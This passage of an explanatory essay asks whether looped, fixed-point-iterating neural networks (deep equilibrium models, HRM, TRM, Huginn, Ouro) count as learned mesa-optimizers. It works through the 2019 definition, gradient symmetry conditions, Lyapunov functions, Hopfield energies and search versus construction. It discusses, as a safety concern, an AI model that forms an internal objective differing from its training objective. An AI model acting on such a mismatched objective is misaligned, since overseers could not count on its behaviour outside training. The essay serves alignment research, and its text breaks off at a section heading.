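# Does iterating a neural network to a fixed point count as learned mesa-optimization?

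## Networks that iterate to a fixed point, and the definition they are tested against

A recurrent-depth network, or looped network, applies one block of layers repeatedly to an internal state, so the user can choose how deep the computation goes. Some of these networks run until the state stops changing, then produce an answer from that final state. They solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and larger versions write text. They tend to solve harder problems when given more steps.

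Mesa-optimization is a term from AI safety research for when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that as it runs, it searches for answers that score well on some internal objective. A network that revises its answer step by step until it stops changing looks much like that. But it may be doing something closer to long addition, which follows a rule at each step without comparing possible sums. Both kinds of process can give the same outputs, so whether these networks are mesa-optimizers depends on how they work internally and on what counts as an optimizer.

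### The update equation

An ordinary feedforward network sends its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent-depth network carries a latent state z, a long vector of activations, and rewrites it with a single learned function f, the update map:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), x)

Here x is the problem, for instance an unfinished Sudoku grid, and t counts the steps. The starting state z(0) may be a constant or random noise. After the last step, a decoder, often only a layer or two, maps z to an answer. Because f uses the same weights at every step (weight tying), a hundred steps need no more parameters than one.

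Weight tying can help a network generalize, as well as saving parameters. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) compared a 42-block feedforward network with a weight-tied network of the same depth on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. Both solved about 94 per cent of their training puzzles. On new puzzles the feedforward network, with 105.6 million parameters, solved only 2.6 per cent; it had more or less memorized its training set. The tied network, with 5 million parameters, solved 32.6 per cent, and increasing its depth sixteenfold, with a training schedule to suit, raised that to 74.7 per cent.

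A fixed point is a state z that the update map f does not change, so f(z, x) = z. The residual, ‖f(z, x) − z‖, is the size of the next update, and it is zero exactly when z is a fixed point. Neither definition depends on correctness, so a network can settle on a state that decodes to a wrong grid, called a spurious fixed point. Real runs seldom bring the residual to zero, so Huang and colleagues prefer to speak of attractors, which are states, or small sets of states, that nearby states move towards under repeated updates.

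### Small problems in training, large ones afterwards

Much of the current work goes back to *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), in which Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on easy versions of three tasks and tested them on harder ones. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and the output gives, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits. In the maze task, they trained on 9×9 mazes and were tested on 13×13 mazes. In the chess task, they trained on 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385 and then had to find the best move in harder puzzles.

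Looped networks did better when they ran for more steps than they had in training, though the gains in chess were modest. With the extra steps, they got more than 90 per cent of the longer bit strings right, whereas feedforward networks of up to 528 layers never exceeded 53 per cent on the 40-bit strings. Maze networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70 per cent when run for five more steps.

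Schwarzschild and colleagues also decoded the state after every step to see how the answer developed. On bit strings, the early positions settled before the late ones, much as they would for a person working from left to right. In one maze, the output after four steps showed two routes leading away from the start. By step seven only the correct route remained, but at step nine a few pixels had flipped and the answer was wrong again.

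That last detail was a general weakness. Networks that had found the answer lost it if they kept running, which Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. The 2021 design received the problem only at the start, so it could not recover anything the state lost along the way. Their first remedy, which they named recall, feeds the original problem back in at every step, which is why x appears in the update equation above.

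The second remedy changed the training. For each batch of problems, the procedure runs the network for a random number of steps without recording gradients. It then starts afresh from the resulting state, runs another random number of steps, and adjusts the weights to bring the final answer closer to the correct one. This trains the network to improve states that are half finished or partly wrong. Because the number of earlier steps varies and the network has no record of it, the procedure also discourages routines that work only at a particular step. Bansal and colleagues call the resulting term the progressive loss. They combine it with the ordinary loss, computed after a full run of 30 steps, in proportions that vary by task.

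With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 97 per cent of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps, while the older design solved none. Networks with both changes that were trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97 per cent of 59×59 mazes on average, compared with 83 per cent for networks with recall alone. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 steps.

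They also changed the state of networks that had already finished. When they overwrote the state with zeros after 50 steps, the network solved its maze again. When they substituted the state from a different maze, the network still reached a solution to its own input maze. The change between steps shrank as the runs went on, as expected near a fixed point. The final state of these networks therefore depends on the problem and hardly at all on the starting state, a property called path independence.

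### Solving for the fixed point directly

If only the fixed point matters, a network may not need to reach it one layer at a time. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, had already drawn this conclusion for networks that process text. They observed that in weight-tied models each further layer changes the state less than the one before. So they replaced the stack of layers with a standard numerical root-finder, which searches for the state z at which the residual f(z, x) − z is zero. They used Broyden's method, which builds up an estimate of how the residual responds to changes in z and uses it to take larger, better-directed steps than plain iteration does.

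Training such a model raises a difficulty, because ordinary backpropagation retraces every step of the computation and must store them all. Bai and colleagues avoided this with implicit differentiation. At a fixed point z*, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights θ is

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ (∂f/∂θ)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to z at z*. The route to z* appears nowhere in the formula, so memory use stays constant however long the solver runs. In their experiments it fell by up to 88 per cent.

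A deep equilibrium model contains a solver that searches for a state with a small residual, but its designers chose that solver from a numerical library, and training supplied only f. Training may even make the solver unnecessary. *Solve the Loop* (2026) applies the same idea to newer language models and reports that the first guess gradually moves closer to the fixed point during training. With the solver switched off, its 140-million-parameter model matched or beat Parcae, a looped model of the same size that ran for eight steps.

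### The systems in dispute

Four of the relevant networks are small puzzle solvers. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces HRM, in which a fast module runs towards a local equilibrium, then a slow module updates once and restarts the fast one. HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples per task. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and reports that this raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55 to 87 per cent. Equilibrium Reasoners (Huang and colleagues) keep a TRM-type loop and add random starting states and a little noise, which raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 99.8 per cent with long runs and 128 restarts per puzzle. The networks in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) learn a function that assigns each latent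 state a single number, its energy, and each step moves downhill on that function. They reach 99.9 per cent.

The other two are language models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts: a prelude that encodes the text, a core block that loops, and a coda that predicts the next token. In the paper's tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Huginn scored zero with one pass through the core and between 35 and 42 per cent, depending on the grading, with 32 passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which comes in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro runs the text through its whole stack of layers up to four times, and a learned gate can end the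 loop early.

"Iterating to a fixed point" describes some of these systems better than others. Zhu and colleagues train Ouro to predict text well after each pass, and no term in their loss rewards convergence. Wang and colleagues justified HRM's training method by assuming that its states converge. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that nothing guarantees this, noting that HRM makes only four updates before the assumption is used and that the slow module's residual stays well above zero throughout the example Wang and colleagues published. TRM doesn't make this assumption and works better than HRM, so these loops don't need exact convergence to be effective.

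### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". The paper defines a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies, strategies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches possible network weights for ones with a low loss, and so does a planning program that compares possible plans.

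A system can achieve a result reliably without being an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization procedure. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing earlier, by considering various shapes and choosing this one. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier usually doesn't need to optimize anything itself.

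Evan Hubinger defended this insistence on internal structure in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He argued that two models can behave identically throughout training, one because it searches for outputs that meet an objective and the other because it has a large stock of heuristics. Their behaviour in training can't show which is which, but they may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger also said that estimating how often gradient descent will produce optimizers requires knowing their internal structure, and in particular whether it is simple for training to find. The definition is hard to apply, however. Asked how many existing networks were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said that he had no idea, because nobody could look inside them well enough to tell.

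The 2019 paper defines five terms, which a Sudoku network can illustrate. The base optimizer is the training process. The base objective is the criterion it uses to select weights, here the mismatch between the network's grids and the correct ones. If the finished network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it uses to select among its candidate outputs is the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the goal an observer would infer from watching the network, or more formally, what a perfect method for deducing goals from behaviour would recover. For a good Sudoku network, that is presumably "fill in the grid correctly".

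Every trained network has a base objective, and Hubinger and colleagues allow that arguably everything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective. In this setting the mesa-objective cannot be a copy of the base objective, because the base objective compares the grid with an answer key that the network does not have when it runs. Any standard the network applies to its own states must depend only on the puzzle and the state. It might count broken Sudoku rules, or it might measure something that correlated with correct grids in training but does not elsewhere. Mesa-optimizers became a safety concern because such a mismatch is possible.

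### Three requirements

To call a recurrent-depth network a mesa-optimizer in this sense is to make three claims about it.

1. It searches. There is a space of candidates, and the steps of the loop look through that space, in whatever order and however efficiently, for better ones.
2. It represents an objective. Something in the network scores the candidates, and the score helps to determine which of them prevails.
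3. Training found the optimizer. The procedure that does the searching is a product of gradient descent on the weights, and no designer wrote it into the architecture.

The first two make up the definition of an optimizer, and the third follows from the prefix *mesa*. Hubinger and colleagues touch on the third in a footnote about Universal Planning Networks, which plan by running gradient descent inside the model. They call this optimization "built-in" and add that a similar system might learn everything, including the internal optimization steps, since other researchers had already trained recurrent networks to carry out optimization algorithms.

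A network can meet some of these requirements and miss others, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different requirements in mind. The definition itself is also somewhat loose. "Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but another of its footnotes leaves open whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

### Algorithms of either kind

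Every trained network runs a learned algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues use that phrase for whatever training produces, whether or not it is an optimizer, and gradient descent is itself a fixed, mechanical algorithm. The dispute is therefore over which kind of algorithm a looped network runs. Asking whether the network is an optimizer or "just running a learned algorithm" poses a false choice, which has to be dropped before the other versions of the question can make progress.

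Two update maps show how little the equation z(t+1) = f(z(t), x) decides by itself. Suppose first that f takes a small step downhill on an energy function E:

f(z, x) = z − α∇E(z, x)

Its fixed points are the states where the slope of E is zero, and the states it passes through on the way are successive attempts at a low value of E. Now take the prefix-sum task, and let the state hold one bit z_i for each position i. At every step, each position adds its own input bit to its left neighbour's current value and keeps the remainder after division by two:

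z_i(t+1) = (z_{i−1}(t) + x_i) mod 2, with z_0 = 0

After k steps the first k bits are correct, so a string of n bits is fully correct after n steps and then stops changing. The rule works from any starting state, repairs any damage to the state and needs more steps for longer strings. Its only fixed point is the correct answer. Yet it never compares one string with another, and nothing in it could be called a score.

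The trained networks behave very much like this second rule. Bansal and colleagues flipped single bits of the input after their prefix-sum networks had finished, and found that recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit got closer to the end of the string, as it would if the correction travelled from left to right. This does not establish that the networks learned the rule, let alone that maze or Sudoku networks work similarly. But it does mean that convergence, recovery from damage and better answers with more steps can all occur without search, so none of them proves that a network is searching. The conditions under which convergence implies that some quantity is being minimized are a separate, mathematical question.

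### The case for each answer

The case for calling these networks optimizers can start from their design. Geiping and colleagues motivate Huginn's architecture by comparing it with gradient descent, which begins at a random state and repeats one simple operation that uses both the current state and the data. Their loop does the same, and they note that without the data at every step it could not represent gradient descent on even the simplest bowl-shaped functions that depend on the data. Training in the style of Bansal and colleagues rewards the update map for improving whatever state it receives, so the map might naturally learn an internal measure of which states are better. The results of Huang and colleagues are consistent with this view. Longer runs refine an answer, restarts reach answers that a single run misses, and the run with the smallest residual is usually right. They write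 that "inference acts as an adaptive search", but caution that a small residual is a good guide only after suitable training and does not guarantee a correct answer. The comparison with gradient descent shows that the architecture could implement an optimizer, but not that training produced one.

The case against calling looped reasoners mesa-optimizers is that their evaluations don't appear to guide their updates. HRM and TRM have a halting head, a small output that predicts whether the current answer is correct, and other systems monitor the residual. But Chen and colleagues observe that these evaluations only decide when to stop or which of several runs to keep, while the update itself is "not guided by any explicit assessment of the current state". If that is right, the update doesn't meet the second requirement. Chen and colleagues are recommending a rival architecture, however, and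 they describe the wiring that designers chose, so their description would miss an assessment that training had built into f. Still, the prefix-sum rule shows that a loop can work without a hidden score, so the burden of proof is on those who claim there is one. In the rival architecture, the Energy-Based Reasoner, every step descends an explicit objective, but designers specified the descent and training supplied only the energy landscape, so it isn't a clear case of learned optimization either.

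## When a convergent iteration is minimizing something

Gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to a fixed point, but so does the prefix-sum rule, which contains no score. Whether a convergent process is also minimizing something depends on what counts as "minimizing". Most update maps don't qualify if every step must follow the slope of a single function, but nearly every convergent process does if it's enough for some quantity to fall at every step.

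In *Differentiable Forward and Backward Fixed-Point Iteration Layers*, Jeon, Lee and Choi (2020) treat gradient descent as a popular kind of fixed-point iteration. They built two types of network layer, one that updates its state with a small, ordinary neural network and one that takes gradient steps on a learned cost function. Both are guaranteed to converge if the update brings any two states closer together, so a layer's type can't be inferred from convergence alone.

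### The symmetry condition

An update map f performs gradient descent if its displacement, f(z) − z, equals −∇V(z) for some function V. (A constant step size makes no difference here, because V can absorb it.)

The test for this uses the Jacobian of f, the square table of its partial derivatives:

J_ij = ∂f_i/∂z_j

The entry J_ij of the Jacobian of f is the rate at which component i of the new state changes as component j of the old state changes. The Jacobian is symmetric if J_ij = J_ji for every pair, so that j influences i with the same strength and sign as i influences j. If f has continuous derivatives everywhere, the displacement f(z) − z is the negative gradient of some function exactly when the Jacobian is symmetric at every state. Subtracting z from f(z) changes only the diagonal of the Jacobian, so it doesn't affect the symmetry.

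One direction of the proof is short. If V exists, each off-diagonal entry of J is −∂²V/∂z_i∂z_j, and the order of differentiation does not matter. For the other direction, one constructs V by adding up the displacement along a straight line from the origin:

V(z) = −∫₀¹ (f(sz) − sz) · z ds

Symmetry ensures that every other path from the origin to z gives the same total, so V assigns each state a single height, and the displacement is the downhill slope of V. The condition "the whole of space" matters here because, if the space of states has a hole in it, a displacement can pass the symmetry test everywhere and still circulate around the hole.

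For a latent state of 1,000 numbers, the condition requires the two entries in each of the Jacobian's 499,500 off-diagonal pairs to match at every state. An ordinary block of layers is unlikely to satisfy this unless its designers build in the symmetry or training happens to produce it.

Passing the test does not guarantee convergence either. In one dimension, f(z) = −2z is a gradient step on 1.5z², but the step is too long. Starting from 1, the state goes to −2, then 4, then −8.

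### A spiral and a descent

A two-dimensional example shows convergence without gradient descent. Let f(z) = Az + b, with

A = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]] and b = (1, 0)

The new first component is 1 minus half the old second component, and the new second component is half the old first one. Starting from (0, 0), the state moves to (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5), then spirals in to the fixed point (0.8, 0.4). Each step multiplies the error, z − (0.8, 0.4), by the matrix A, which rotates it by 90 degrees and halves its length.

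The Jacobian of a linear map is its matrix, here A, which is not symmetric because its off-diagonal entries are −0.5 and 0.5. So the spiral is not gradient descent on any function. At every point on a circle of radius 1 centred on the fixed point, the displacement has a component of 0.5 in the anticlockwise direction. If the displacement were the negative gradient of some function, that function would fall by 0.5 × 2π = π over a full anticlockwise lap. But the lap ends where it began, so the function must have the same value at both ends.

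Changing one sign produces a true descent. Let S = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] and keep the same b. The map Sz + b is a gradient step of size 1 on the quadratic

E(z) = ½z₁² + ½z₂² − ½z₁z₂ − z₁

as one can check by differentiating: −∂E/∂z₁ is 1 + ½z₂ − z₁, and −∂E/∂z₂ is ½z₁ − z₂, which are the two components of the displacement. Chen, Reisinger and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Deep Architectures with Reasoning Layer*, analyse networks that end in this kind of loop, in which a neural network supplies the symmetric matrix of a quadratic energy and gradient steps then minimize it.

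| Step | Spiral (A) | Squared distance to (0.8, 0.4) | Descent (S) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.05 | (1, 0.5) | −0.625 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.0125 | (1.25, 0.5) | −0.656 |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.0031 | (1.25, 0.625) | −0.664 |
| Limit | (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | (1.333, 0.667) | −0.667 |

The two runs are identical for the first two steps, and both halve the distance to their own end point at every step, so neither convergence nor its speed distinguishes them.

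Eigenvalues offer a practical way to detect asymmetry in a trained network. A real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, but those of A are ±0.5i, and complex eigenvalues produce rotation. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists real eigenvalues at every equilibrium among the standard properties of gradient systems.

In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) measured the eigenvalues of FPRM, a puzzle-solving network that loops until its latent state changes little. On one Sudoku puzzle that FPRM solved, the dominant eigenvalues near the stopping point were about −0.13 ± 1.03i. The paper uses them to explain why FPRM fails to settle completely and draws no conclusion about gradients. But gradient descent requires symmetry at every state, so a single state with complex eigenvalues shows that FPRM's update on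 that puzzle is not plain gradient descent on any function of its latent state. How common this is across puzzles and networks remains to be measured.

### Something always falls

The table also shows that the squared distance to the spiral's end point falls by a factor of four at each step. A function that decreases at every step like this is a Lyapunov function. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, defines a strong Lyapunov function of a map as a V for which V(f(z)) < V(z) whenever f(z) differs from z. *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) notes that researchers often call such a function the energy of the system, by analogy with physical systems that lose energy. The word can make the function sound like part of the mechanism, though it may only be a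 tool for analyzing the system.

Stable convergent systems have Lyapunov functions in general, and for many of them the construction takes one line. Suppose that the distance to a fixed point z* eventually shrinks geometrically, so that after k steps it is at most Cqᵏ times the initial distance, for some constant C and some q below 1. Write fᵏ(z) for the state k steps after z, and let

V(z) = ‖z − z*‖² + ‖f(z) − z*‖² + ‖f²(z) − z*‖² + …

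The sum is finite. Taking one step removes its first term, so V(f(z)) = V(z) − ‖z − z*‖², which is smaller than V(z) everywhere except at z*. For the spiral, V(z) is four thirds of the squared distance from z to z*.

Converse Lyapunov theorems extend this to slower convergence. They guarantee a continuous Lyapunov function on the whole region of states that converge to z* if the update map is continuous and z* is asymptotically stable. Asymptotic stability means that states starting close enough to z* stay close and converge to it. A network with several such attractors has a Lyapunov function for each.

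The stability condition does exclude some cases. For example, a state that moves clockwise around a dial and stops at twelve will reach twelve from every starting point, but from just past twelve it has to travel all the way round. A continuous V would have to fall throughout that journey, but its values at the start and end are nearly the same because the journey starts near twelve and ends there. So no continuous Lyapunov function exists. A network that cycles forever between two grids can't have a strong Lyapunov function either. The claim that a network minimizes something in this sense therefore has some content, but not much more than the claim that it settles down stably.

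Even the prefix-sum rule can be described as minimizing something. Any error moves one place to the right at each step and eventually drops off the end of the string. Give an error in position i of an n-bit string the weight n + 1 − i, and let V be the total weight of the errors. If bits 2 and 5 of a five-bit string are wrong, V starts at 4 + 1 = 5 and falls to 3, 2, 1 and 0 over the next four steps. The rule never computes V, and could not, because computing V requires knowing the right answer.

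Hubinger and colleagues faced the same problem with behavioural objectives. A bottle cap's behavioural objective might assign 1 to whatever the cap in fact does and 0 to anything else, which they regard as neither interesting nor useful to know. We compute the sum above by running the network to the end and then scoring each state by its distance from the final state. The sum therefore describes the trajectory but can't explain it, because an objective that explained it would have to be available before the final state is known.

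### A change of metric

Another argument for calling the spiral a descent is that many practical optimizers don't follow the raw gradient either. They multiply it by a symmetric positive definite matrix, often called a preconditioner, which stretches some directions and shrinks others but keeps the step pointing downhill. This is steepest descent under a different metric, or measure of distance. If these methods count as gradient descent, perhaps the spiral should too.

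Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that, in continuous time, any process that steadily lowers a loss is equivalent to preconditioned descent on that loss, if the preconditioner may vary from point to point. They study learning rules that change a network's weights, but the algebra applies to any vector, and they mention that time can stand for the layers of a network. One of their examples is a stable linear system with an asymmetric matrix, which is the continuous counterpart of the spiral. They show that the result also holds for small enough discrete steps on a smooth loss.

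For the spiral it holds exactly. Let V be half the squared distance to (0.8, 0.4), so that its gradient at the starting point (0, 0) is (−0.8, −0.4). Multiplying this by

P = [[1.4, −0.3], [−0.3, 0.6]]

gives (−1, 0), and the step in the opposite direction is (1, 0), which is where the spiral goes. P is symmetric with eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so it is a legitimate preconditioner. At the next state, (1, 0), the matrix [[0.6, 0.3], [0.3, 1.4]] does the same job.

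The matrix had to change between the two steps because, with a constant preconditioner, the Jacobian at the fixed point of any smooth V would have real eigenvalues, and the spiral's are imaginary. So the spiral counts as descent only if the metric rotates with the state. Preconditioners that adapt to the problem are common in optimization, but this one was chosen, state by state, to reproduce a step that was already known.

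Shoji and colleagues also measure how much distortion is needed. If ψ is the angle between the actual step and the straight downhill direction, the least distorting metric stretches one direction (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|) times as much as another. This ratio is 1 for plain gradient descent and becomes very large when the step is nearly at right angles to the slope. The spiral's steps are about 27 degrees off, which gives a ratio of 2.6, so it descends this V fairly directly.

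However, the score depends on a V that somebody has to supply first. McLachlan and colleagues prove that, for discrete maps, having a strong Lyapunov function V is equivalent to having an update of the form "negative definite matrix times a discrete gradient of V". A discrete gradient is a version of the slope that accounts exactly for the change in V over a finite step, and the matrix need not be symmetric. Rewriting an update as descent therefore adds no evidence beyond the existence of V, which itself requires almost no assumptions.

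### Hopfield networks, where symmetry supplies an energy

Some networks do have an energy that one can evaluate without knowing how the run will end. The classic case is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, which, as Daulbaev and colleagues recall, updates a binary pattern until it matches a stored memory. Each unit s_i is +1 or −1. The connection between units i and j has weight w_ij, and each unit has a bias b_i. One unit at a time computes its input,

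h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j + b_i

and takes the sign of h_i as its new value, or keeps its old value if h_i is zero. If the weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji) and no unit connects to itself, every change of a unit lowers the energy

E(s) = −½ Σ_ij w_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i b_i s_i

When s_i changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by −h_i Δs_i. The new value of s_i has the same sign as h_i, so every flip lowers the energy. There are finitely many patterns, so the energy cannot fall forever, and the network must stop changing.

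The argument requires symmetric weights. The energy depends on the sum of w_ij and w_ji for each pair of units, while unit i responds only to w_ij, and the two agree only if the weights are equal. Suppose two units have no biases, and unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, so that w_12 = 1 and w_21 = −1. If they update in turn, they cycle through all four patterns forever. This is a binary version of the two-dimensional spiral, but without the shrinking.

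A Hopfield network is a much stronger candidate for an optimizer than the spiral. Its energy is a fixed function of the weights and the current pattern, ranks patterns the network has not visited, and explains each step. But no unit calculates the energy, because each unit responds only to its own input and the energy depends on all the weights together. In networks built on a learned energy, such as the Energy-Based Reasoner, the forward computation does calculate the energy.

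### Convergence by construction

Designers can guarantee convergence without defining an energy function. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) started from the maze and prefix-sum networks of Bansal and colleagues, which were often unstable. In 30 such networks trained on prefix sums, the layers of the loop typically had spectral norms above 1. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector, so the state could grow at each step until the numbers overflowed.

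Their remedy was to make the update map a contraction, meaning that for some constant K below 1,

‖f(z, x) − f(w, x)‖ ≤ K‖z − w‖ for all states z and w

The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point for each problem x, and convergence to it from every starting state. To enforce the bound, they divide each set of convolution weights that acts on the state by slightly more than its spectral norm, and use only activation functions that never stretch distances. An ordinary skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can push K above 1, so they use a weighted average of the two instead. They keep K close to 1 because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring positions, and a loop that settled too quickly would stop before distant parts of the problem had affected each other.

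None of these constraints makes the Jacobian symmetric. They supply a Lyapunov function, the distance to the fixed point, but no energy in Hopfield's sense. They also apply whatever the weights are, so an untrained block with random weights under the same constraints would converge just as surely, to a meaningless state. When the architecture guarantees convergence, observing convergence gives no information about what training has produced.

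Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, reach a related conclusion. They show that many common activation functions each solve a small minimization problem. The rectified linear unit, for instance, replaces a number with the nearest non-negative number. But when the same group of such layers repeats and the process converges, its limit solves a variational inequality that in general does not come from a minimization problem. A variational inequality requires that, at the solution, a certain field of forces does not push towards any permitted alternative. If the forces are the slopes of a convex function, the solution minimizes that function, but the forces need not be the slopes of any function. The limit does minimize something when, for example, one weight matrix in the block is the transpose of the other, which is again a symmetry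 condition.

Trained networks often lack the contraction property. Daulbaev and colleagues disabled FPRM's stopping rule and ran it for 8,000 steps on 128 new Sudoku puzzles. On 75 per cent of them, a numerical probe still found a direction in which the update enlarged small differences. Their own network, GFPR, has a weaker guarantee than contraction. Its state is a set of probabilities over the digits for each cell, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map from such a space into itself has a fixed point, whatever the weights. Whether the loop reaches a fixed point, and whether that point is the right one, depends on training.

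### Is self-consistency an objective?

The residual, ‖f(z, x) − z‖, is a better candidate for an objective than the distance to the end point, because computing it takes only one application of f and doesn't require knowing the end point. In a contraction, each step multiplies the residual by at most K, so the residual is a Lyapunov function. In the spiral, it goes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

Deep equilibrium models aim at it explicitly. Bai and colleagues define g(z) = f(z, x) − z and have the solver take steps of the form

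z ← z − αBg(z)

where α is a step size and B approximates the inverse of the Jacobian of g. The solver stops when the size of g falls below a set tolerance or when it runs out of steps. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) reports that Anderson's method has since become popular because it costs less and performs better. That method mixes several recent states, with weights chosen to make the corresponding mixture of their residuals as small as possible, so it solves a little minimization problem at every step.

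Bai and colleagues stress that the output does not depend on the choice of root-finder. If there is only one fixed point, plain iteration can reach it too, using the residual only to decide when to stop. The same f can therefore give the same answer with or without a procedure designed to make the residual small. A definition based on internal structure, such as the 2019 definition, has to treat these two cases differently.

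But the residual doesn't measure correctness. A spurious fixed point has a residual of zero even though it is a wrong answer. In an extreme case, f could send every state to the same grid, whatever the clues, and that grid would be wrong for almost every puzzle.

In practice, a vanishing residual is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer. Daulbaev and colleagues found that GFPR settles on a stable but incorrect grid for a few Sudoku puzzles, and HRM also has spurious fixed points. FPRM solved 89 per cent of 1,000 test puzzles, although none of its final states was close to a fixed point. The median residual was about 3 per cent of the size of the state, and none fell below 0.1 per cent. For GFPR's wrong grids, Daulbaev and colleagues suggest restarting and choosing among the results by how badly each breaks the rules of Sudoku. This measure is an objective over answers, and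 it would rule out a wrong grid even when the residual is small.

It can also be unclear which map a state should be consistent with. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, studied loops that add the encoded problem u to the state before each pass through the learned block. After a change of variables, each step averages u with the output of a rescaled version T of the block:

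z(t+1) = ½u + ½T(z(t))

The averaging makes the whole step a contraction even if T stretches distances, provided the factor is less than 2, so the state converges geometrically to an end point z. This is a fixed point of the whole step but generally not of T. It is a compromise between the encoded problem u and what the learned block T would produce by itself. The residual ‖z − T(z)‖ equals ‖u − z‖, the distance between the end point and the encoded problem, so it is zero only if u was already a fixed point of T.

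Self-consistency is therefore an objective over latent states that a solver can pursue. It helps find correct answers only when training has shaped f so that correct states stay fixed and incorrect ones change, which would explain why the restart with the smallest residual is usually right in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. In that case, f itself distinguishes correct states from incorrect ones. It might do so by scoring them or by applying local rules that happen to leave only correct grids unchanged, as the prefix-sum rule does for strings of bits, and the residual would look the same in both cases.

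## Whether the steps search among candidates

The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires search, so an update map that applies local rules without scoring grids does not qualify. A search evaluates several candidates, meaning alternative answers or partial answers that the process could end up with, and uses the evaluations to choose which to keep or try next. A different evaluation would therefore have led to a different choice.

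A process can also construct a single answer piece by piece. Sudoku allows both construction and search. A constructing solver looks for an empty cell whose row, column and box already contain eight different digits between them, writes in the ninth, and repeats. It never takes a digit back. On hard puzzles it eventually finds no such cell, and a typical computer solver then starts to search. It tries a digit and works out the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it erases everything since the trial and tries another digit. The solver thus evaluates candidate digits by checking for contradictions, and this determines which digit stays.

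Construction and search tend to leave different traces. A construction doesn't revise the parts of the answer it has finished, and if each step completes a fixed amount, the size of the problem determines the number of steps. A search discards candidates, and it can take much longer on one problem than on another of the same size. These traces are only indications, since a search can find the right candidate early and a construction can correct mistakes.

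The type of problem a network solves is a poor guide to whether it searches among candidates. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task that looks like pure search. The network sees between three and eight numbers and a final value, and must recover the missing operators. Given 3, 4 and 5 and the value 35, for example, it should find (3 + 4) × 5. With eight numbers there are 4⁷, or 16,384, ways to fill the gaps. Yet a network without a loop solved 78.5 per cent of new problems whose values lay in the range used for training, though only 7.5 per cent of those with larger values. A network with a fixed stack of layers can't try thousands of combinations one after another, so it had presumably learned regularities that made trying them unnecessary. The paper's looped model scored 96.3 per cent and 71.2 per cent on the same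 two sets of problems. It generalizes far better, but these scores don't show whether it tries combinations.

### Bits that settle from left to right

The clearest early sign that the steps construct an answer comes from the 2021 prefix-sum networks, which settle early bits before late ones. In the 40-bit example that Schwarzschild and colleagues decoded, the last bits didn't settle until the final iteration, the 11th.

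However, the architecture accounts for much of this pattern. These networks are convolutional, and each layer passes information only between neighbouring positions. One iteration has four such layers, and the encoder and decoder together add four more, so after t iterations an output bit can depend only on input bits at most 4t + 4 places away. The fortieth output bit depends on the first input bit, 39 places away, so it cannot be reliably right before the ninth iteration. Any method that solved the task in this network, including a search, would have to settle the later bits in later iterations.

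A fairer test needs a network in which distant positions can communicate in a single step, as they can through a transformer's attention layers.

### A frontier that advances at a fixed speed

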